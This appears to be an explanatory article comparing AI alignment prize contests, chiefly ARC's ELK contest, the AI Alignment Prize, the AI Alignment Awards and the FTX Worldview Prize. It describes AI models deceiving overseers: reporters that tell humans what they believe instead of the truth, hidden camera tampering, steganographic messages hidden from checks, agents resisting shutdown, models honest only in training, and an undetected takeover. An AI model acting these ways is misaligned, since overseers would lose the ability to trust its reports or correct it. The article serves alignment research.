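# The Alignment Research Center's ELK prize compared with other AI alignment prize contests

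## The ELK prize: the problem, the rules and the results

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Since 2017, several organizations have offered cash prizes for ideas in the field or for forecasts about AI. Some hoped to reach new people and hear new ideas, some wanted arguments strong enough to change a funder's beliefs, and others wanted a result they could measure.

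The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran one of these contests in January and February 2022. ARC is a nonprofit founded in 2021 by Paul Christiano, who had earlier helped fund the AI Alignment Prize. It has no connection with the ARC Prize for the ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC asked for proposed solutions to a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI model to answer honestly about what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. No proposal solved the problem, but the rules did not require a solution to win a prize.

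### The diamond in the vault

The problem comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a long technical report published shortly before the contest opened. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) retold its main example for newcomers. A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system does. One part of that system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. People rate predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good.

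The video can look good even when the diamond is not safe, because the search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. This information is the latent knowledge, which a person watching the video cannot access.

ARC's setup therefore includes a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can train the reporter on simple scenarios where they know what happened. But two quite different reporters would do equally well on that training data:

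- A direct translator answers by reporting what the internal state says is true.
- A human simulator answers by predicting what a human observer would believe.

In simple scenarios, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. When the tampering is too clever for any human to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that even training on a flawless list of answers does not favor the truth over what the questioner believes to be true. Karnofsky notes that if the list contains human mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

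ARC wanted a change to the training procedure that would make direct translation the easier rule to learn. Such a change usually adds a penalty to the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. The obvious penalties, on complexity or computing time, backfire in ARC's worst case. That case assumes that the predictor and the human describe the world in very different terms, which ARC models as two Bayes nets (graphs of variables with probabilistic links between them), one enormous and one small. Translating from the enormous net to the small one may take an arbitrarily long and slow program, while simulating the human may take a short and fast one. Either penalty then pushes training toward the human simulator.

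### What an entry had to do

ARC works on such problems as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker looks for a counterexample, which is a possible scenario in which that strategy produces a dishonest model. The scenario does not have to be likely. Karnofsky explains this severe standard by saying that alignment theory has few natural checks on whether an insight matters, and that researchers who drop an idea as soon as they can imagine it failing get through many ideas quickly.

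The contest invited outsiders to take one turn as the builder. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, listed nine features of a possible world, drawn from counterexamples ARC already had. In that world, for example, simulating a human takes little computation, the predictor may work out what a person will believe before it works out what is true, and some tampering is undetectable however long anyone investigates.

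1. The entrant described a training strategy precisely enough for ARC to understand how to carry it out.
2. The strategy had to work in a world with all nine features at once. Alternatively, the entrant could argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted one another.
3. ARC tried to break the strategy. If the published counterexamples were enough, the entry missed the bar.
4. If ARC had to assume something new about the world, the entry won a prize, even though ARC had just broken it.

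The list of counterexamples could also grow while the contest was open. When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could post the idea with a counterexample that later entries also had to survive, so late entrants could face a harder test than early ones.

A proposal that cleared the bar earned $5,000. The advertised top prize was $50,000, for a proposal that ARC had not considered and either found promising enough or needed a new idea to break. ARC offered intermediate amounts for promising ideas it already knew, new counterexamples and clarifications of the problem. An entrant could also submit a vague strategy with an argument that all strategies of that kind fail. All awards were at ARC's discretion, and ARC conceded that the rules "aren't fully precise."

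ARC also paid four people for proposals they had made before the contest: David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). It then added the counterexamples to their ideas to the list that new entrants had to beat. The payments seem to have had some of the intended effect, since one recipient wrote in the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals* on the forum LessWrong that the award made them want to try harder at ELK.

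ARC promised to try to answer every clarifying question, "no matter how 'dumb'," and to reply to rough outlines with a short judgment, ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify." It warned that it might run out of time if it received many entries. ARC originally planned to judge entries through the end of January and kept the option of stopping early. One reader commented that this made them much more hesitant to put in the work. The eventual deadline was February 15.

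The help fits what ARC said the contest was for. ARC said a "major purpose" was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it. Working on ELK was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace." Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, said more bluntly that the contest existed mostly to find potential researchers for ARC to hire. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who can play the builder's part well has shown much of what ARC was hiring for. Karnofsky also warned readers that most of them would spend over half their time just trying to understand the rules.

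### One proposal from entry to verdict

When the Alignment Research Center announced the results, it grouped about 90% of the submissions into families and explained how the approach in each could fail. The family in which entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI best illustrates the difference between submissions that won a prize and those that received a $1,000 honorable mention.

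The idea grows out of a simpler one, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Two situations can produce identical video even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has taken it and hacked the camera in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both situations, while the direct translator gives different answers. The simpler idea fails because a reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a human would find consistent with the video, then answer as if that story were true. Its answers then vary without depending on what happened to the diamond. The published list already covered this case, and the best proposals of this kind got an honorable mention.

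The better version rewards variation only if it is useful. A second AI, the auxiliary model, tries to use the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations, the numbers inside the network. The reporter scores well when the auxiliary model does. Honest answers about hidden events should help, because they simply summarize part of the predictor's internal state. Random stories should help much less, at least if the auxiliary model has too little computing power to work backward from a story to the activations that generated it.

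ARC broke this with steganography, which hides a message in an innocent-looking text. A reporter can vary the phrasing of an answer without changing its meaning, and the auxiliary model can learn to read the variations as a code. The reporter can also encode a message in its yes-or-no answers to all the questions on which a human is unsure. Such a code can carry more information than honest answers would. In ARC's view, channels like these are essentially always available, so the breaker had assumed nothing substantially new about the world. Proposals that failed at this point got $1,000.

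Some entrants anticipated the problem. They stripped the wording out of the answers or allowed only questions with a few possible answers, and they required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that a reporter could no longer make up each one separately. To get around these fixes, the reporter has to choose an entire possible world, consistent with everything the human believes, and hide its message in that choice. ARC's toy example was a set of answers about the dark side of the moon, which nothing else in the scenario constrains. Leaving out irrelevant questions rules out that example, but not cases where tampering is plausible, because the video in those cases leaves many facts open, including whether any tampering took place.

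ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this with a feasible amount of computation. It had to assume that one could, and it counted this as "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world," so these entries won prizes. One entrant with a proposal of this kind reported winning $10,000.

Another entrant objected in the comments that ARC had misclassified one of their proposals. In that proposal, a model learned to generate the predictor's activations from a question and an answer, then picked whichever answer made the real activations most probable. Hiding messages does not help such a model. An ARC researcher replied that he had misremembered the entry, agreed that it looked more promising than the versions that steganography defeats, and sketched a different counterexample that he had not yet fully worked out.

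### Entries and payments

ARC judged the contest in two parts, starting with every proposal that arrived before January 14. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards. The largest award was $20,000, to Sam Marks, and the others were $5,000 or $10,000 each. ARC counted eight winners, but its list has seven different names, with Jacob Hilton appearing once alone and once with Holly Mandel. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible as a board member.

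ARC received 197 proposals in total and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions. The prizes totaled $250,000, or about $7,800 each on average, and the honorable mentions totaled $24,000. A little over a quarter of the proposals won a prize or an honorable mention.

ARC's total of $274,000 almost certainly includes the first round, because ARC gave it as the total for January and February together. The four retroactive awards, together worth $11,000, seem to be separate from that total, because two of them ($2,000 and $3,000) are too large for an honorable mention and too small for a prize. If so, ARC spent $285,000 on awards.

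No entry came near the advertised top prize. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 25 forecasters had put the chance of a $50,000 award at 31% in *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022), which resolved as "No" in March.

### What ARC made of the entries

ARC wrote that several submissions contained "perspectives, tricks, or counterexamples that were new to us," and that the number and quality of entries had surprised it. It also wrote that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

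Many people suggested using AI assistants or debates between AIs to help humans label the data better. ARC had already addressed this in its original report, where the simulated human has such help. Others proposed more or sturdier sensors, but the problem concerns cases where nobody can prevent tampering. Some proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agree, which helps little if they are all human simulators.

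A more interesting group of proposals involved training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, in the hope that a reporter that starts out honest would need only small updates to stay honest. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers hold some version of this view. Its counterexample was a predictor that acquires a fundamentally new way of modeling the world. Even if the new method has almost no weight in the predictions at first, an honest reporter needs a whole new translation for it, and adding a human simulator may be simpler.

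So much overlap is a poor return on a quarter of a million dollars if the contest was meant to collect new ideas. It is less disappointing if the contest was meant to teach a method, because people who independently arrived at the same proposals as ARC's staff evidently understood the problem.

ARC admitted that its judging involved "many fuzzy judgment calls" and that its standards were slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest. It expected that it had made plenty of mistakes and said it did not have time to correct them. It also cautioned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's worth, since many entries with interesting ideas were defeated by a counterexample already on the list.

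ARC's announcement gives no figure for the staff time the contest took or for any hires that came of it. According to *ARC is hiring!*, its hiring notice from the same months, ARC had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to add one or two more. With a staff that small, the time spent on the contest cannot have been trivial. ARC wanted applicants who were excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples found in the ELK report. By June 2023, according to ARC's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, the permanent theory team consisted of those two and Jacob Hilton, one of the first-round winners. The contest may have led to his hiring, but ARC does not say so, and he may well have joined without it.

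ARC launched another contest in 2026, this time with a numerical score. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes ARC's earlier prizes in a footnote as "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda" than the new one, but does not specify which description applies to which prize. ELK was the focus of ARC's research in early 2022, so "less central" hardly fits, while "more pedagogical" matches what ARC told entrants at the time.

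### ELK at ARC since the contest

When ARC published the results, a reader asked how it now saw the problem. Xu answered that ARC did not know how to solve it, but he thought ARC was making rapid progress. After about nine months of work, he said, ARC had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" and had not hit anything like a fundamental obstruction. He put the chance of solving the entire problem in the worst case at "maybe 1/3rd."

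ARC stopped collecting proposals of the kind it had paid for and turned to what it would mean to explain a neural network's behavior. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond and the cameras, and addresses how to distinguish cases where the model predicts a safe diamond from cases where it predicts a convincing fake. In 2023, ARC described the approach as first finding an explanation of why a network does well on its training data, then flagging any new input on which the network's internal behavior is unusual. At that point, ARC still named the ELK report as the description of its high-level agenda.

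By 2025 the work had become more mathematical. ARC's recent posts concern "mechanistic estimation," which means estimating a network's average output by analyzing its weights, at least as well as one could by running the network on many sample inputs. One ARC researcher wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022. But David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC for a little over a year, explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he had become skeptical of the agenda.

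Christiano came back as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Xu's estimate of one in three was for a different goal, so Christiano's figure is not an update of it. Christiano wants efficient, automatic explanations of how trained models behave, but he says ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks. One use he sees for such explanations goes back to the worry behind ELK. They could help predict when a model's answers will stop being accurate, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

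In the comments, Christiano describes asking an estimator how likely an incident would be to look horribly wrong if people investigated it. The estimate should jump when a model begins a takeover, unless people would miss the takeover even after investigating. That exception is the case of the vault with undetectable tampering, and he admits that his suggestions for handling it are far from foolproof.

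Researchers elsewhere have also kept working on the question, and some have reached a more pessimistic answer than Xu's. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty as a system accurately reporting its beliefs about the world and, as its title indicates, presents a negative result.

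## Contests meant to bring new people and ideas into alignment research

ARC hoped its contest would teach people to think about ELK and help ARC find people to hire. Two other contests, one before ELK and one after, had much the same purpose. Their organizers argued that alignment is important, that few people work on it and that many more could. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), announcing the AI Alignment Prize, called it a "difficult, important and under-studied problem." Five years later, the organizers of the AI Alignment Awards wrote that they knew of only "a handful of serious attempts" at the two problems they had picked. They expected anyone who could reason well about those problems to be well suited to alignment research, and they told people with no experience in the field, "you're our main target audience."

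### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev started the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017 with $5,000 from Paul Christiano, who also had the final say on the winners. Entries could present technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about AI smarter than humans. They had to be new and publicly posted, but they could be any length, and blog posts were accepted. One LessWrong reader wrote after the first round that they might have entered if they had realized this.

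| Round | Entry period | Entries | Awards | Minimum pool | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 3 to December 31, 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January 15 to April 1, 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | April 15 to June 30, 2018 | 12 (participants) | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July 15 to December 31, 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The payments add up to $60,000. A LessWrong page about the prize gives the total as $50,000, but it lists the same amounts for the four rounds as the table, so its total is wrong.

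In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) declared the first round a success and tripled the prize pool. The $5,000 first prize went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. His post *Goodhart Taxonomy* classifies the ways optimizing a stand-in for a goal can fail to achieve the goal. Two of the other five winners had no affiliation. One of them was John Maxwell, a name that also appears on ARC's list of retroactive ELK awards.

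Several people won more than once. Garrabrant won in three rounds, once jointly with Abram Demski. Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, won in three, and Alexander Turner won in two. Those eight awards, out of 17, account for $38,000 of the $60,000.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suspected that entries had fallen because two and a half months was too short, so they kept the fourth round open until the end of the year. After it drew ten entries, the organizers closed the prize, writing in *Announcement* that it had "stimulated a lot of good work" but was not worth continuing in its current form.

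In the comments, Slepnev said stopping had been his suggestion. He thought novelty had attracted many of the early entrants, and that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He expected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. Prestige was a stronger incentive, in his view, but it would shrink along with the number of entries. He also admitted that "it's not fun to work on a project without growth."

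One reader objected that four rounds were too few to establish a trend, and that fewer entries would give each entrant a better chance of winning, so the number of entries should level off. Another suggested that about 30 people had tried early on and were then discouraged by how polished the winning entries were, as this reader had been in the second round. Mowshowitz promised to write up his lessons from the prize within a month. Readers reminded him several times, and one later looked for the write-up but could not find it.

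### Did the prize produce additional work?

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) announced that the second round's $5,000 first prize had gone to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on how reinforcement learners can become misaligned. A reader complained that the paper was 67 pages long and already under way when the contest opened. The reader saw no point in the award if the aim was to produce work that would not have been done without the prize. After the last round, another reader said the prize had in a sense failed because it rewarded people who would have done the work anyway, and that this had put the reader off entering.

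However, one winner, Garrabrant, said that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20% written, and that he probably would not have finished it without the prize. He also credited the prize with getting him to write publicly at all. Kosoy, who won the third round with an essay setting out her "learning-theoretic" research agenda, thought she would probably have written it much later or never without the prize. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but felt that an essay was suitable for this prize.

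Winners have some reason to speak well of the people who paid them, but both accounts are specific, and Kosoy's explains exactly what the prize changed. Neither gives money as the reason. An amateur who was spurred to put real effort into alignment after the first round was confident that it was "not about the money" and guessed the prize had shown that serious researchers wanted input from amateurs.

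However, Garrabrant and Kosoy already worked on alignment, so the prize drew more writing from existing researchers. ALTER, an organization that supports Kosoy's agenda, later tried to recruit others to work on it by offering $50,000 for the best contribution submitted before October 2023, along with the possibility of a research job.

Turner is a better example of a newcomer. When a commenter observed that none of the winners seemed to have a full-time project outside alignment, Turner replied that during the third round he was doing research on computational molecule design and finishing coursework. He had worked on his winning idea, "whitelisting," in his spare time, probably for five to ten hours a week. But he had developed it for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and then extended it for a statistics project, so the prize almost certainly didn't get him started.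 When he won again in the fourth round, CHAI (2019) announced the award as a success for a former intern.

The prize's funder seems to have opposed limiting awards to work done because of the prize. Replying to the complaint about the 67-page paper, a commenter who was apparently Christiano argued that good alignment work should be consistently well paid. He said the limit would save him some money, but every winner would then need to make it look as though the prize had made a difference.

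Another commenter defended paying established researchers for the first year or more, arguing that talented outsiders would work to catch up only once they believed the funding would continue. In the commenter's view, expecting outsiders to beat the best existing work within six months assumed that alignment is fairly easy and that many people are good at it. The argument is reasonable, but it requires organizers to commit to future rounds in advance. The AI Alignment Prize announced one round at a time and closed after 14 months, so it never properly tested the idea.

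By the end of the discussion, a commenter who appears to be Slepnev had concluded that there were better uses for the money than a prize for the best work. The commenter thought beginners needed "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes," perhaps through a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

*AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) recommends using prizes when it is hard to predict who will win and easy to verify a solution, but concedes in a footnote that a prize may not cause the winning work. Austin, a commenter on the post, thinks prizes are "great at surfacing talent" and that people overrate the amount of prize money relative to actively recruiting potential entrants and giving them fast feedback.

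### The AI Alignment Awards

Akash Wasil and his co-organizer announced the AI Alignment Awards in November 2022, nine months after the ELK deadline. They set two problems, whereas the earlier prize had left the topic open.

- **Goal misgeneralization** occurs when an AI agent keeps its abilities in situations unlike its training but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose that in every training maze the exit is behind a red door. The agent may learn to look for red doors, and in a new maze it will find its way skillfully to the wrong place. As with the two reporters in ELK, the training data cannot distinguish the intended rule from the unintended one.
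- **The shutdown problem** is how to ensure that a powerful AI system, which might resist being turned off, remains open to it. Researchers call the broader property of accepting correction corrigibility.

Entrants first sent in 500 words. If there were many entries, undergraduates and graduate students who worked on alignment would screen them before senior judges saw them. The organizers would often ask for longer versions of promising entries, so that nobody spent months on proofs or experiments before hearing whether the idea was good. They also accepted new examples of goal misgeneralization and sharper definitions of either problem, so entrants could win without proposing a solution.

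The AI Alignment Awards advertised a top prize of $100,000, though the organizers warned that most awards would be between $1,000 and $20,000. They extended the deadline from March 1 to May 1, 2023, and published the results in July. The contest received 118 entries, a little over half as many as ELK, and awarded seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totaling $61,000. In their results post, the organizers wrote that five people received honorable mentions of $1,000, but they listed six, one of them anonymous, so the contest awarded either $66,000 or $67,000 in total.

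Open Philanthropy lists its grant for the contest as $75,000 over 18 months and says it updated the amount in January 2024. An outdated set of rules, which the organizers had mistakenly posted on their website, allowed up to $500,000 in awards to entries that passed the first screening. Open Philanthropy may well have adjusted the grant after the judges awarded far less than the organizers had been prepared to pay.

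In some of their comments, the judges seem to assess people more than ideas, which makes sense if the contest was looking for researchers. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a mathematical framework describing how a system can come to pursue something that merely correlates with its intended goal. John Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes," but praised Ruthenis's unusually strong grasp of the issue.

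Another award fits that purpose less well, because the winners would almost certainly have written their paper without the contest. Ethan Perez and three colleagues won $6,000 for using language models to generate 154 datasets for testing other language models. Perez was an advisor to the contest, so the organizers divided the money among his three coauthors.

### Two winning entries on shutdown

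The largest award, $16,000, went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Nate Soares and colleagues had argued in 2015 that this is difficult to achieve with agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley proved two theorems suggesting that it is difficult even with agents that meet weaker conditions. Roughly, the more useful such an agent is, the more often it will try to influence whether the button gets pressed.

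A shutdownable agent therefore has to violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley examined them in turn and chose to drop completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If an agent is exactly indifferent, adding a small bonus to one option makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's alternative is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains even when one option gets such a bonus. For example, a person torn between two careers will usually still be torn if one pays an extra hundred dollars.

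Thornley proposed giving the agent such a gap between any two courses of events in which the button is pressed at different times. The agent would then have no reason to give anything up for a later shutdown, but it could still prefer good results to bad ones when the shutdown time is the same. Developers would train it by putting it in the same environment repeatedly and rewarding it for choosing evenly between different shutdown times. He called the training method speculative and warned that the agent might lose the gaps as it became more capable.

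Soares, who judged the entry, liked how it broke the problem into finer assumptions and examined which of them an agent could do without. He called it "a great start" but wanted it to be "significantly more distilled" and to explore in more depth the consequences of giving up standard axioms of rational choice.

Thornley kept working on the idea. He developed the theorems in an article for the journal *Philosophical Studies*. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), he and several coauthors trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose roughly at random between shorter and longer runs while still pursuing their goal effectively within each. He set out the broader proposal again in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). The organizers had hoped for this kind of sustained research, although it is unclear from his abstract whether he would have started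 it without the contest.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short proof that two attractive conditions conflict. First, if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. Second, if one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it does not, the agent should prefer it, whatever the two actions do to the chance of shutdown. Four actions are enough to produce the conflict, as in this made-up case:

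| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 11 | 2.9 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

The first condition makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C and D to A. The agent's preferences are therefore circular, so any design for a shutdownable agent must give up at least one of the conditions. Soares expected the result to be useful for checking other proposals.

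### The dispute over the judges

The original panel consisted of Soares, Wentworth, Richard Ngo and Lauro Langosco. A commenter who posts as JanB thought it would look "very weird" to machine-learning researchers. From a quick look at the judges' profiles, he counted one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among the four. He expected them to judge well, but feared that outsiders would see a community with hundreds of thousands of dollars and no senior researcher willing to take its ideas seriously.

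Sam Bowman, a machine-learning researcher, agreed. He wrote that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small circle would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, and that the damage could offset much of the benefit of any good entries. He was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, which he thought partly avoided the problem because it had a more precise scoring rubric and a larger, more diverse panel.

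The organizers replied that they had chosen from the few people who had thought hard about these two problems. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Soares was first author of a foundational paper on corrigibility. Several machine-learning researchers had seen the plans and had not called them extremely weird. The organizers would have preferred measurable criteria too, but did not think anyone had yet defined the problems well enough. In any case, they had not designed the contest to attract established researchers.

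JanB was not convinced. He guessed that more than 60% of the people in his lab would react as he and Bowman had described if they looked up the judges. Neither side had much evidence, since his figure was a guess and the organizers did not say whom they had consulted. The organizers' point about the target audience is a good answer to the worry that established researchers would not enter, but it does not address Bowman's concern about what those researchers would think of the field after seeing the contest.

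Koen, a commenter who had worked on corrigibility for years, had a different complaint about the panel. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals. He also said that 500-word entries judged by students made this an essay contest, and that calling it a research contest might offend actual researchers. When the organizers explained that promising entrants would go on to write something longer, he found the contest less weird and advised them to say so on their home page. He offered to join the panel, and the organizers asked him to email them. Soares, Ngo and Wentworth judged the final round without him, and Langosco helped with the first.

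## Contests that pay for changing a funder's forecasts

A foundation that plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety relies on a few guesses, such as how soon very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. If those guesses are badly wrong, much of the money may go to the wrong things. A $1.5 million prize is half of one percent of a $300 million budget, so it is worth the money if it makes the rest of the spending even slightly more effective.

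The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, acted on this argument in September 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) thought it possible that their concern with AI was "a misguided sideshow," that they should focus on AI even more, or that they were working on the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true. They also wanted to find out whether large prizes are a good way to give money away, and whether experts who dismissed speculation about AI could refute it if paid to try.

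### How the AI Worldview Prize worked

The fund published its estimates for three propositions, along with the levels at which a changed estimate would earn a prize.

| Proposition | Estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses much of its potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
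| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The fund used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI systems that would transform the world just as profoundly. Beckstead described the estimates, which were his own, as betting odds he considered fair. Each lower threshold is about half his estimate, and each upper one is a little more than double.

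The fund offered four levels of award:

- $1.5 million for moving either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75%.
- $500,000 for moving any of the three estimates to a threshold in the table.
- $200,000 for a new standard reference on one of the questions, or for the standard critique of the fund's position, even if no estimate reached a threshold.
- $50,000 prizes for the three analyses that most informed the fund, and $15,000 for each of the next three to ten. The fund guaranteed at least six of these smaller prizes unless entrants won larger ones.

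An essay that persuaded Beckstead to lower his estimate for AGI by 2043 from 20% to 9% would have passed the 10% threshold and earned $500,000. An essay that brought him down to 2% would have earned $1.5 million. The first essay moves his odds against AGI by 2043 from 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and the second moves them to 49 to 1, so in terms of odds the second has to be about five times as persuasive for three times the money. An essay that left him at 12% would have earned nothing for the shift, though it could still have competed for the smaller prizes.

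Nuño Sempere, a commenter, disliked these thresholds and proposed paying for every shift in proportion to its size. He pointed out that two essays might change the fund's mind only when taken together, and that an entrant who knew of evidence on both sides had a reason to present only one side. The rules did let the fund split an award between entries that reached a threshold together, but only at its discretion.

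Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in reply for rewarding large shifts much more than small ones. Suppose a funder considers two scenarios equally likely and divides its money evenly between them. If an argument raises one scenario to 51%, the funder moves 1% of its money, and that money does about 1% more good than it would have. If the argument raises it to 60%, the funder moves 10% of its money, which does about 10% more good. The second shift is ten times as large but worth about a hundred times as much, or $3 million rather than $30,000 on a budget of $300 million. The exact figures depend on how quickly extra spending on each scenario loses its value, but Cotton-Barratt thought the pattern was fairly general. Sempere accepted that large shifts might be worth much more to the fund, but still thought that paying for information was safer than paying for changed minds.

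### The funder as judge of its critics

A funder that judges arguments against its own views has an incentive to find them unconvincing. Beckstead and colleagues conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit that it had been a mistake. They still kept the final decision for themselves, because they wanted to improve their own estimates and only they could tell whether an argument had done so.

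As a check on the fund's decisions, the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. would choose a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest awards, the fund would pay $200,000 or more to at most one entrant per proposition. It would also add smaller prizes if the panel recommended them. The fund admitted that nobody had shown superforecasters to be better at long-range predictions and described them as a lay jury.

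The separate panel gave entrants some protection against a stubborn judge, and one commenter called it a credible sign of good faith. But the panel would see only entries that had attracted upvotes or nominations, mostly on forums where, according to the commenter Guy Raveh, the experts already shared the fund's views or were even more pessimistic. It also did little to protect the fund from its own mistakes, since the fund could pay the $200,000 without changing its views. The philosopher David Thorstad suggested addressing the problem more directly by putting people who were less worried about AI on the main panel.

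### What else commenters expected to go wrong

Beckstead asked readers to predict why the contest might fail to change the fund's mind. The most popular answer came from Habryka, who had started writing a case for higher risk but did not know which of Beckstead's beliefs to address. Beckstead replied that he broadly agreed with a 2021 report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, and that it would be useful to explain why the probabilities in its argument should be different.

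The commenter nostalgebraist observed that Open Philanthropy, whose reports the fund relied on, had already paid experts to review them. Several reviews were critical. The economist Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low." Nostalgebraist saw little reason for a skeptic to spend weeks on another review if these had changed nothing, at least until the fund explained why they had failed. Tom Davidson, who wrote the reports, answered that he had published a response to every review and that several were more favorable than the quotations suggested. That is a fair defense of the reports, but a skeptic deciding whether to enter would still have wanted an example of criticism that had changed a forecast.

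The fund said in its announcement that it might be working on the wrong parts of the problem, but Michael Dickens pointed out that an essay proving this would not have changed any of the three probabilities on which the prizes were based. He also thought it would be much easier to change the fund's estimate of the cost of solving alignment by a factor of ten than to cut its estimate of the risk from 15% to 1.5%, although both changes would affect the value of the work equally. Beckstead said the fund had started with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

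Other complaints were about the conditions of entry. Linch thought three months was enough to write down an argument someone already had, but not to discover a new one. Another commenter objected that the fund did not promise to read every entry. About half the winners of an earlier Open Philanthropy contest had received almost no attention online, so a fund that relied on upvotes might have missed them. Grant Fleming worried about the ban on information that could be dangerous to publish. Someone who thought AGI was far off because researchers were neglecting an essential component would have to name the component, and might be disqualified for it.

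Yonatan Cale feared that entrants would argue against positions the fund did not hold, and that the fund would then treat its unclaimed $1.5 million as evidence that it had been right.

### The collapse of FTX

Nobody found out which of these predictions was correct. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's staff had resigned on November 10. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, six weeks before the contest's deadline. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its committed grants. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarizing a Reuters report, described some researchers who never received promised money and others who were trying to return theirs before anyone ordered them to. Beckstead added a note to the contest announcement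 saying that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

By then, entrants had published a good deal of work. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists long posts by Katja Grace, Steven Byrnes and others. One entrant, porby, had taken about a week away from business unrelated to AI to write *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*. Porby thought it extremely unlikely that the essay would exist without the prize or some other payment. The Future Fund never paid for the essay, which is one of the clearest examples from any of these contests of work that would probably not have been done otherwise.

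### Open Philanthropy's replacement

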